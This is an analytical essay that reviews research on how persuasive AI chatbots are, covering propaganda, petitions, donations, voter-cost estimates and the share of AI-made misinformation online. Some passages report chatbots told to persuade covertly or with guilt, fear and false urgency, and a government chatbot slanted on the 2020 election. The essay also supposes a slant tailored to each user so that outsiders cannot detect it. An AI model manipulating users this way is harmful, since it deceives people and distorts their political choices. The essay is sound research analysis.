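Even an old model can write effective propaganda. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) gave some people real propaganda articles and others articles on the same subjects by GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Among people who had read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the claim the propaganda was meant to support, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version.

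GPT-3 therefore had about five-sixths of the human writers' effect. Using it would save a propagandist work but would not add much to what propaganda could already do.

### Who directs the chatbot

This evidence may mean that AI helps whoever instructs it, whether they want to spread falsehoods or correct them. The results for GPT-4o, Claude, Grok and Gemini support that view. A more hopeful reading is that people who ask an ordinary chatbot about a false claim usually get a correction. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The Brennan Center's testers likewise could not get chatbots to endorse election conspiracy theories.

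Chatbots are also fairly resistant to repeated false claims. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that seven models affirmed a false statement in 0.08 to 12.3 per cent of their responses when a user kept insisting on it. Chatbots are less reliable in the first hours after an event, when little verified information is available. After a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, chatbots gave contradictory and false answers to people who asked for updates, according to NDTV's *From 'Still Alive' To 'Satirical'*.

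The hopeful reading better describes how the popular chatbots behave today. Social media feeds don't normally correct the false posts they show, so chatbots may be an improvement in this respect. But a chatbot's behaviour depends on its owner's choices. Burris (2026), in *Trump admin chatbot changes answers to spin 2020 election lies*, reports that CNN's fact-checker noticed that the US government's chatbot had changed its answers about the 2020 election and no longer exposed Trump's false claims about it. A propagandist who runs a model privately can give it any instructions they like, so the symmetric reading fits that case better.

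The benefit of an honest chatbot also depends on whether people trust it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. But trust helps dishonest chatbots too. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction the model argued, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its answers were badly wrong.

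## Does AI persuasion change what people do?

Changed opinions disrupt a society only if people act on them, and often they don't. In the conspiracy experiments, chatbots that promoted a theory changed people's beliefs far more than their willingness to post about it, and the posts were hypothetical. Other recent experiments measured what people did, mostly by giving them a chance to sign a petition or give away money.

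### Petitions and donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, run in September 2025 and March 2026. The researchers assigned each person one of eight real petitions from campaign groups, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then chatted with a language model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, such as recycling. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

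Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition. To sign, people had to enter a name and email address and agree to receive emails from the group. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The persuasive chats raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in September and 19.7 points in March. The March experiment used newer models and more persuasive strategies, and replaced two of the petitions. The new strategies can't explain the whole rise, since the effect of the one set of persuasive instructions used in both experiments also grew, from about 12 to 16.2 points.

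The effects on money were smaller. In September, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give some of it to the group behind their petition. The persuasive chats increased the average gift by 8p. Participants could also raise more for the group by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. Those who had heard the case for the petition made 2.3 more clicks on average, worth about 7p. But the difference was not statistically significant without the child poverty petition, so the evidence that a chatbot can get people to make a tedious effort is weak. The chats had a clearer effect on an easier choice. When people could switch the donation to another charity, those who had heard the case were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the group.

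*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found a more mixed pattern. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They compared the chatbot with a static message by having a control group read cards that argued for one side. On public policy, the chatbot increased petition signing but had no detectable effect on donations. In a simulated investment task, it made people more likely to stake a bonus on the portfolio they had chosen, but no more likely to ask for a financial adviser. In a task about food supplements, it had no detectable effect on either action measured, paying for a trial or asking for a health adviser. The researchers invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements but led participants to believe they were real.

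Akbulut and colleagues also told some models to use manipulative tactics, including guilt, fear and false urgency. In the policy conversations, these models used them in 30.3 per cent of replies, compared with 8.8 per cent for models given only a hidden goal. The extra manipulation did not get significantly more people to act.

### Changing minds and prompting action

In the petition experiments, the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in September and eight strategies in March. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 in September and 0.18 in March, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. A correlation close to 1 would have meant that approaches that changed opinions more also gained proportionally more signatures.

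These correlations compare groups of participants who heard different approaches, so they don't show whether a person who changed their mind was more likely to sign. They are also imprecise, because they use only 15 data points for September and eight for March. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 for September and from −0.6 to 0.8 for March, so a moderate link is still possible. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they gained, which makes any link harder to detect.

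There is firmer evidence that giving people facts changes their opinions more than most other approaches do, but doesn't gain more signatures. In September, telling a model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other persuasive instructions, yet the two approaches raised signing by similar amounts, 12 and 13 points. In March, the same instruction was among the best of the eight at changing opinions but the worst at gaining signatures. Approaches that participants said had taught them more also changed opinions more, but did not gain more signatures.

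| Strategy in March 2026 | Extra signatures per 100 people |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Ask for gradually larger commitments | 20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The results for the other four strategies fell between those in the last two rows. These strategies appealed to emotion, self-image, the regret people might feel if they did nothing, or evidence that one person's action makes a difference. Facts still had a large effect, with 16 extra signatures per 100 people. But all eight strategies gained at least that many, including some that did not measurably change opinions.

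A likely reason is that opinions changed mostly among participants who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second *mobilisation*, which means getting people to act on a view they already hold. Someone who wants to protect woodland may never have been shown a petition, and more facts about trees won't make them much more likely to sign one. The comparison between supporters and others was exploratory, so it needs repeating. The researchers did test whether supporters' opinions were already too near the top of the scale to rise much, and found that this did not explain the difference.

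This limits what the larger body of opinion experiments can predict about what people do. A campaign seeking signatures would have picked the least effective of the eight strategies if it had based its chatbot's instructions on those experiments.

### Chatbots against professional fundraisers

In their contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a test with real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a text conversation with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group had a non-political chat before deciding.

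The AI raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but total donations did not differ by that much, because people in the control group could donate too. The ratio is uncertain because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference between the AI and the canvassers is much more certain, at 14.7p with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. The AI got more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

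The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve in practice, a strategy from the petition experiments. The canvassers were again limited to text. The AI had also beaten canvassers at changing opinions, so a persuader who is good at changing minds can also be good at prompting action, despite the low correlations between strategies.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donations. This is a serious weakness for a charity that depends on monthly gifts. It matters less for a campaign that needs people to act only once, because a signature still counts after the signer loses interest.

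### From a petition to a vote or a riot

Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are legal and take little effort or money, and many people already thought the causes were good. Participants could act on the same screen within moments of the conversation, and the researchers had paid them to listen. Some may have signed because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to, which was easier to guess after hearing the case for a petition for seven minutes than after discussing recycling.

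Field experiments suggest that effects may be smaller elsewhere. During the 2024 presidential election, Thad Kousser and colleagues tested messages intended to build trust in elections (Scimex, *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*). The messages raised neither turnout nor general confidence in elections among conservative voters in Texas, although similar messages had produced large positive effects in survey experiments.

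The largest experiment on whether text messages increase voting covered about 7.1 million Americans in 2018. The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026). That figure includes people who were sent a text but didn't read it. If only a tenth had read it, the effect on readers would have been 2.5 points, still far below the effects on petitions. A conversation might have a larger effect than a one-way text, but a voter also has to remember on election day and get to a polling place.

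In the same experiment, messages that only told people to vote early did not increase turnout, because the people who responded would have voted anyway. Some of the extra petition signatures may likewise have come from people who would have signed a similar petition later.

Chatbots can raise turnout a little among people who already use them. In *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, Mann (2020) found that reminders and polling information from Resistbot, a political chatbot that predates ChatGPT, raised its users' turnout by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. These people had sought out a political service, so they were probably easier to mobilise than the general public.

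The petition researchers say that higher-stakes actions, including vaccination, still need testing. The estimates for vaccine-sceptical links on Facebook covered only people's intentions to get vaccinated. Discouraging vaccination may be easier than getting people to sign a petition, because a doubtful person only has to put off booking an appointment. The same may be true of discouraging people from voting. The petition and donation experiments tested only whether AI could get people to act, so they can't show how easily it could discourage them from acting.

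Protest is closer to what the experiments tested, since an organiser also has to turn sympathy into action. Helping people plan when and where to act was one of the better strategies for petitions, and it is much of what a protest organiser does. But marching takes hours and can be dangerous. Many people will go only if they expect a crowd, which a private conversation with a chatbot can't provide by itself.

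These results can't be used to estimate AI's effect on violence. Joining a riot is much riskier than signing a petition, since it can lead to injury or prison, and most people believe that rioting is wrong. Researchers could not ethically run an experiment that tried to persuade people to riot. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary of research by the UK's AI Security Institute, mentions reports of extremist groups using AI to scale up recruitment. Those reports are a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the fact that these groups use AI is poor evidence that it helps them recruit.

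### Why supporters may matter more than converts

In an election between two candidates, converting an opponent changes the margin by two votes, while mobilising a supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home changes it by one. But the effect of a riot or a campaign of harassment depends on how many people take part, and people who disapprove but stay at home don't offset those who join in.

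Suppose that 20,000 people in a city of a million are hostile to refugees, and that 1 per cent of them, or 200 people, would join an attack on a hostel. A campaign that made another 2,000 people equally hostile would add 20 attackers if they were just as willing to act. A campaign that converted nobody but raised the share willing to act from 1 per cent to 3 per cent would add 400. A survey of the city would find almost no change in opinion in either case.

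These numbers are invented, but the Russian social network VK's effects on protest and hate crime fit the same pattern, since both seem to have depended largely on existing discontent or hostility.

Misinformation rarely converts people, but it can still help a propagandist by mobilising those who already agree. A false story that reaches only committed believers may give some of them a reason to act that day. Believers are also easier to reach, since they are more likely to answer a message from their own side.

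On the other hand, committed supporters already hear from parties, activists and friends who want them to act. A chatbot adds something only if it reaches people these others have missed, or gets people to act when the others could not. The petition experiments could not test this, because they compared the chatbot with a conversation about something else. The only human mobilisers directly compared with a chatbot in these experiments were the canvassers, who were strangers asking for part of a £1 bonus. A friend who offers a lift to a demonstration might be much more effective than they were.

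## How many people can AI persuasion reach?

The people in the persuasion experiments had agreed to take part, mostly for money. A campaign or propagandist has to find an audience, and the size of that audience matters as much as the effect on each person.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps. A person must first *receive* a message, by coming across it and giving it some attention, and then either *accepts* it or doesn't. The share of a population that a message persuades is the share who receive it multiplied by the share of receivers who accept it. If 3 per cent of adults receive a message and 10 per cent of those accept it, it persuades 0.3 per cent of adults.

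In a paid experiment, nearly everyone receives the message, a condition researchers call *forced exposure*. This is a good way to measure whether people accept the message, but it can't show how many would open the chatbot by choice. Those who would may also be unusual. Someone who enjoys arguing about politics is more likely to agree to chat about it, and probably has firmer opinions than most.

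### What it costs to persuade a voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to combine both steps in one estimate. They first ran two experiments on acceptance, with 10,417 participants in total.

The first experiment concerned lower college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college. Others chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI.

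The second experiment used a newer Claude model, 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements, and two more issues, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of restrooms. The chatbot again had no advantage over the advertisements, which did slightly better on the full five-point scale.

Chen and colleagues then estimated what each method would cost outside a survey. For the advertisement, they started from the 5 points that lasted a month. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of that effect would survive if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 per cent, with a range of 1 to 60 per cent. The researchers used the lowest answer because field studies often find minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. One per cent of 5 points is 0.05 points, or one viewer in 2,000. Practitioners put the price of an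 advertisement at $50 per 1,000 views, so the 2,000 views needed to persuade one viewer would cost $100.

For the chatbot, the researchers kept the full 5 percentage points, which means one conversation in 20 persuades someone. They tried three ways of finding people to talk to.

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter (20 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
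| The same, with $1 offered for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, the paid survey website | $2.39 | $48 |

In the cheapest of the Meta campaigns, $96 of advertising and $168 of gift cards produced 102 conversations. A conversation counted if the person typed at least one statement. Only 73 people typed two or more, and counting just those would raise the cost to about $73 per persuaded voter. Running the model cost around 5 cents per conversation, so almost all the money was spent getting people to talk, and cheaper AI would hardly change the totals.

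The result that AI is cheaper depends on assuming that the advertisement keeps 1 per cent of its survey effect while the chatbot keeps all of it. If the advertisement kept 14 per cent, the median expert's estimate, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. The advertisement becomes cheaper once it keeps a little over 2 per cent. If the chatbot also kept only 14 per cent, its cost would rise to between $341 and $526.

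It is reasonable to treat advertisements and chatbots somewhat differently, because viewers can look away from an advertisement, while someone who types replies is paying at least some attention. There is also good evidence for a low figure for advertising. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites a review of 40 field experiments that found an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections, and a study that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. But if advertisements are so much less persuasive in real campaigns than in surveys, chatbots are probably less persuasive there too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and their transcripts suggest that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or readier to engage than people recruited through Meta.

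A "persuaded voter" here is someone who came to support a tuition policy. Chen and colleagues count each one as a vote, but they didn't ask participants whether they had changed which candidate they supported.

### Why chatbots were harder to scale

Chen and colleagues concluded that traditional campaigning was much easier to expand than AI persuasion. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to every one of them would gain 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered $1, and 73 of them, fewer than 1 in 100, had a conversation of at least two statements. At that rate, showing it to 130 million people, about half of all American adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. A party might do worse, because a university ran the advertisement and people tend to respond better to universities than to other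 sponsors. By comparison, YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million people, which would gain 21,000 votes on the researchers' assumptions.

On those figures, the gap looks smaller than the conclusion suggests. For every 10,000 people who see it, the YouTube advertisement persuades 5 and the invitation to chat persuades about 4. So few people accept the invitation that the chatbot loses slightly more of its effect than the advertisement does under the 1 per cent assumption. The chatbot's practical disadvantage is that a campaign can show the same person an advertisement every week, whereas people who ignore one invitation to chat will probably ignore the next.

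The chatbots in these experiments were also less persuasive than those in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a study by some of the same researchers. The newer chatbots had an effect of 20.3 points on tuition, compared with 13.5 for advertisements, and 13.6 points on the minimum wage, compared with 5.9. They may have been more persuasive partly because they wrote more, with a median of 614 words per conversation in the August 2025 experiment, compared with 281 in the earlier study's second experiment. The researchers measured these effects only immediately afterwards, so the table is based on the assumption that they fade as before, leaving 5 of every 13 points. It uses the earlier prices for conversations and views.

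| Issue and effect sizes | Chatbot | Advertisement keeping 1% of its effect | Advertisement keeping 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition, 2025 study | $48–74 | $100 | $7 |
| Tuition, 2026 study | $31–47 | $96 | $7 |
| Minimum wage, 2026 study | $46–70 | $220 | $16 |

Better models cut the chatbot's cost on the issue of tuition by about a third. The assumption about exposure to advertisements changes their estimated cost 14-fold, so we would learn more from a field experiment that measured real exposure than from another test of a better model. The experiment should also cover other methods, because Chen and colleagues tested only chatbots. They note that flooding social media with AI-written posts might be more cost-effective, because people don't have to agree to a conversation.

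### From conversations to votes

Suppose a country has 5 million voters, and a campaign's chatbot talks to 2 per cent of them, or 100,000 people. Suppose also that 4 per cent of those people, or 4,000, switch to the campaign's candidate. If 40 per cent of the switches last until election day, the campaign gains 1,600 votes, equal to 0.03 per cent of the electorate.

If the chatbot reaches 50 per cent of voters and nothing else changes, the gain is 40,000 votes, or 0.8 per cent of the electorate. In a contest between two candidates, each switched vote moves from one to the other, so the margin changes by 80,000. That would decide a close election, whereas the 3,200 from the smaller campaign would matter only in an extremely close one.

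Opponents can use chatbots too. If both sides have equally persuasive chatbots and each reaches half the electorate, each gains 40,000 votes from the other and the result stays the same. If one side reaches 50 per cent and the other 40 per cent, the first gains 40,000 and loses 32,000, a net gain of 8,000. The advantage then depends on the difference in reach, so a side gains most when it has an audience its opponent can't reach.

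The figure of 4 in 100 is invented, and it differs from a 4-point shift on an opinion scale. Suppose voters rate a candidate from 0 to 100 and vote for the candidate if the rating is above 50. A conversation that adds 4 points to everyone's rating changes the votes only of people who started between 46 and 50. If ratings were spread evenly, that would be about 4 in 100 voters. In a polarised country, most ratings are close to 0 or 100, and perhaps only 1 in 100 voters is between 46 and 50. The campaign that reached 2 per cent of voters would then gain 400 votes instead of 1,600, even though its chatbot shifted ratings by the same average amount. In a referendum on an unfamiliar question, more people start near the middle, so the same shift would change more votes.

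### Whether people want more misinformation

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that the reach of misinformation depends mainly on demand, and that people can already find as much of it as they want. They also argue that this demand is easy to meet because a particular false story matters less than the broader narrative it supports. Someone who believes that vaccines are dangerous can already find hundreds of stories that support this belief, so AI-written stories will mostly replace others they would have read.

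Conspiracy theories are equally easy to find online in most countries, but they are more popular in countries with more corruption. If availability determined belief, the differences between countries should be small. The pattern fits the idea that people's experience of their institutions affects which stories they look for, though it can't prove that corruption causes the belief.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* adds that people often go looking for misinformation. For example, people with unfavourable views of vaccines are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites. Some people share a story despite doubting it, because it would be interesting if true. Trust in the source also matters, and although AI can improve a video's quality, it can't easily supply that trust. Simon and Altay give the example of a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC, which has more impact than a high-quality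 video shared by an ordinary user because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

The narrow audiences for fake news and Russian propaganda on Twitter in 2016 support this argument. The argument is weaker for misleading content that reaches people through sources they already use. For example, most of the people who saw the Chicago Tribune's story about a doctor's death after vaccination were probably not looking for anti-vaccine material. Simon and Altay also accept that AI content could have more impact on subjects where few messages are circulating, but they see no reason why it would have more impact there than authentic content. Breaking news is one such subject, because people want information before reliable reports exist.

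Demand for misinformation also matters less in a conversation, because someone who asks a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe can get a false answer without wanting one.

### Reactions to campaigning by AI

A campaign that uses a chatbot openly may also annoy the people it contacts. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to contact them. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or a chatbot would contact them, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

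People judged contact by AI more harshly than contact by a human. On seven-point scales, they rated it 0.58 points less acceptable in the United States and 0.55 points less in Britain. They also rated the organisation behind it 0.55 and 0.48 points lower, and were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact. They saw AI contact as a greater threat to their freedom to form their own opinions, though by only 0.19 and 0.27 points. An open attempt to persuade increased that sense of threat much more, by 0.87 and 0.79 points, whether it came from a human or an AI.

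However, people were about as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the human. The estimated difference was 0.02 points in the United States and −0.03 in Britain, and the confidence intervals rule out a difference much larger than 0.2 points either way. Average willingness was slightly below the scale's midpoint for both. In Britain, people who normally avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the idea of a chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward.

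The penalty therefore seems to affect the sponsor's reputation more than its reach. It may discourage a party that needs voters to like it, but a foreign government that hides its involvement risks its reputation only if someone exposes it. The participants were also only imagining the contact, and saying you would talk to a campaign's chatbot takes no effort. On Meta, fewer than 1 in 100 people held a real conversation, even when the researchers offered $1.

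### Chatbots that already have an audience

All these obstacles apply to a persuader who has to attract people to a new chatbot. More than a billion people already use AI, so a company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to pay to reach them. The same is true of a government that can pressure the company, or an intruder who can alter the chatbot's instructions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* warns that someone who gained control of systems people consult about politics could use them for mass persuasion. The change in the US government chatbot's answers about the 2020 election suggests that using a chatbot this way doesn't require an intruder.

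How much this matters depends on how often people ask chatbots about politics. About half of Americans use chatbots, and about a quarter use them every day (Pew Research Center, 2026). But *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8 per cent of American adults were using them for information about that year's elections. Pew surveyed 5,273 people in mid-October, about three weeks before the vote.

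Eight per cent of adults is roughly 21 million people, nearly 20 times as many as Chen and colleagues' Meta campaign would have engaged after reaching half the adult population. At $3.68 each, 21 million conversations would cost over $75 million. American campaigns could easily afford that, but they probably couldn't find that many people willing to talk to a campaign's chatbot, whereas the owners of popular chatbots already have that many users.

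Of the people who used chatbots for election information, 40 per cent wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, or about 3 per cent of all U.S. adults, according to FingerLakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). More of them looked up candidates' positions (76 per cent) or checked things they had heard elsewhere (71 per cent). Eleven per cent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4 per cent of older adults.

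People's actual queries to chatbots show a similar preference for facts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University on two collections of queries, one from Grok and one donated by ChatGPT users. Between 5 and 18 per cent of the queries were political, and far more of these asked for facts than for a judgement such as whom to vote for. This preference offers limited protection against a slanted chatbot, which could answer a question about a candidate's record accurately but leave out the facts that favour the candidate.

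Applying these shares to the imaginary country of 5 million voters gives a range for what one slanted chatbot could do if everyone used it. The effect on each person and the share of that effect that lasts are the same as before.

| Voters the chatbot influences | Share of electorate | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|
| Those who ask for help choosing a candidate | 3.2% | 2,560 |
| Those who ask for any election information | 8% | 6,400 |
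| Everyone who uses a chatbot for anything | 50% | 40,000 |

For the last row to hold, the chatbot would have to influence people who never asked it about the election. It might bring politics into other conversations, but users would notice. It could more easily slant its answers on subjects such as crime or prices, which affect how people vote. People may not consider those answers election information, so the 8 per cent probably understates political use. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15 per cent of 1,892 registered voters polled in May 2026 planned to seek political information from chatbots, but the question was broader than Pew's and measured intentions rather than use.

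Use is also growing. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up Since 2025*, found that 15 per cent of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. Still, 65 per cent never did, and only 1 per cent preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news.

AI summaries in search results reach many more people. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of American adults see them at least sometimes. A summary is a static message, so it should persuade less than a conversation. If a slanted summary had a tenth of a conversation's effect and reached 77 per cent of people, it would gain 6,160 votes in the example, about as many as slanting every conversation about the election.

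Several companies share the market, so no single one could reach all of these people. But a slanted chatbot would avoid one limit on ordinary campaigning, because an opposing party can't make its case inside a company's product. The persuasion could also continue over many conversations. Pew found that one in ten Americans use chatbots for emotional support, and Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them.

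If a chatbot gave everyone the same slanted answers, the slant would be hard to hide, because any journalist could ask the same questions. A slant that varied from one user to the next would be much harder for outsiders to detect. Users don't entirely trust chatbots, though, and 57 per cent of Americans who ever get news from them say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

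## How much AI-made misinformation circulates, and who spreads it?

Nobody has a complete record of what people have made with AI, so researchers search large samples of web pages and posts for signs of AI use. Their estimates range from under 1 per cent to about a quarter, partly because some researchers counted any text that AI had written or edited, true or false, while others counted only posts that users had already marked as misleading.

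### AI text on the web

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detection programs on 5.1 million public web pages from 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that by the end of that period about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text, compared with almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

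Detection programs miss some AI-written pages and wrongly flag some human-written ones. Suppose a program catches 80 per cent of AI pages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If AI wrote 24 per cent of all pages, the program flags 23 per cent, because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. If AI wrote only 2 per cent, the program flags 6.5 per cent, more than three times the true share. Visokay and colleagues estimated the rate of false alarms from pages published before 2022, when almost every flag had to be a mistake, and corrected for it.

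The best-connected sites contain the least AI text. The researchers ranked sites by PageRank, which estimates how often someone clicking links at random would land on each one. Among the few hundred top sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6 per cent of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5 per cent in the lowest group. The two lowest groups, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, account for 79 per cent of the growth in AI text since 2021. AI text therefore probably makes up a smaller share of what people read online than of what is published there.

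Most of this AI-made content probably isn't misinformation either, though Visokay and colleagues did not check whether the pages were accurate. For example, a dog walker who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a price list adds to the 24 per cent without misleading anyone.

### Fact-checked posts on X

Community Notes, a feature of X, provides a public record of misleading posts. Users write notes explaining what is wrong with a post, and other users rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

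Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 posts that received a helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to identify the notes that described the content as AI-generated. By this method, 7.33 per cent of the misleading posts were AI-generated. Compared with other misleading posts, these were more often entertainment and less often negative in tone, and the same model rated them as less believable and less harmful.

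The accounts that published the AI posts tended to be newer and to have fewer followers, and their owners were more partisan, judging by which politicians they followed. The AI posts were still more likely to go viral, so their success evidently didn't depend on a large existing audience.

A later study, *The Synthetic Media Shift*, covers notes up to January 2026. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) sorted about 152,000 notes on misleading images and videos into three types. They called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1 per cent that month among posts of the same medium. They divided each type's share of the viral posts by its share of all the posts. A result of 1 means that posts of that type went viral at the average rate.

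| Type of content | Share of images | Virality ratio, images | Share of videos | Virality ratio, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, with a misleading caption | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |

AI images were over-represented among viral posts by a factor of 1.56, and AI videos by 1.25. If AI makes up 16 per cent of the misleading images, a ratio of 1.56 means it makes up about 25 per cent of the viral ones. Real pictures with misleading captions would still make up more than half. The ratios are averages of monthly figures, and the top 1 per cent contains only about 20 images a month, so a few popular posts can change a month's result substantially.

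AI posts got a larger share of their engagement from likes, and a smaller share from replies and reposts, than miscaptioned posts did. Some people may have liked them just because the picture was striking. That would fit the low believability ratings in the earlier study, although a language model gave those ratings, not the people who saw the posts.

Chrysidis and colleagues checked their labels by hand and agreed with 91 per cent of those for AI images and 87 per cent of those for AI videos. A more serious problem is that the count misses AI content that no note-writer recognised, which may be the most harmful. Note-writers often cite chatbots such as Grok as evidence that an image is synthetic, yet the most accurate of six systems the researchers tested was right about only 70 per cent of images. One specialised detector recognised 75 per cent of the AI images from early 2023 but only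 39 per cent of those from late 2025.

### Why a share of fact-checked posts is not a share of what people see

A post enters these data only if somebody saw it, doubted it and wrote a note, so the 7.33 per cent that Drolsbach and colleagues found may differ from the true share of misleading posts made with AI. If note-writers are twice as likely to catch a misleading post when AI made it, perhaps because errors such as six-fingered hands are easy to point out, the true share is about 4 per cent. If they are half as likely, it is about 14 per cent.

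Misleading posts are also only part of what people see. If 1 in 100 posts in an average feed were misleading, and AI made 7 per cent of those, about 7 in every 10,000 posts a user saw would be AI-made misinformation. The 1 in 100 figure is invented, and neither study of Community Notes gives the real share of posts that are misleading.

The way posts enter the data could also exaggerate how viral AI content is, which may partly explain the 1.56 figure. AI images got their first note after a median of 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for real images with misleading captions. If note-writers tend to overlook AI posts until they have spread widely, many unpopular AI posts will never get a note, and the AI posts that do get one will be more popular than AI posts in general.

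A better estimate would come from counting the AI-made misinformation in a random sample of what users see. That would require X or another platform to share data on what appears in people's feeds.

### Machine writing and AI images on Reddit

Early estimates of AI-made content on the discussion site Reddit were low. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) cites one study in which AI made fewer than 0.5 per cent of image posts up to late 2023, and another in which AI wrote about 2.5 per cent of posts between January 2022 and July 2024. Image and text generators have improved much since, so these figures are weak evidence of current levels.

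La Cava and colleagues searched comments from 2022 to 2024 in 51 popular communities. Detection programs are unreliable on short texts, so they kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, 9 million of 38 million. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the program put the probability at 99 per cent or more. By this measure, AI text was rare overall, but it reached 8.46 per cent of comments in one month in a community for teenagers. In the main politics community it never passed 1.28 per cent. About 2 per cent of active users posted all the detected AI text.

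These numbers could be too low or too high. Lowering the threshold from 99 to 95 per cent doubled the estimate, and a covert campaign might rely heavily on short comments, which were excluded. But the program also flagged comments in the teenagers' community from before ChatGPT existed. These were repetitive and lacked punctuation, and the researchers suspect that older text generators wrote them, though teenagers can write like that too.

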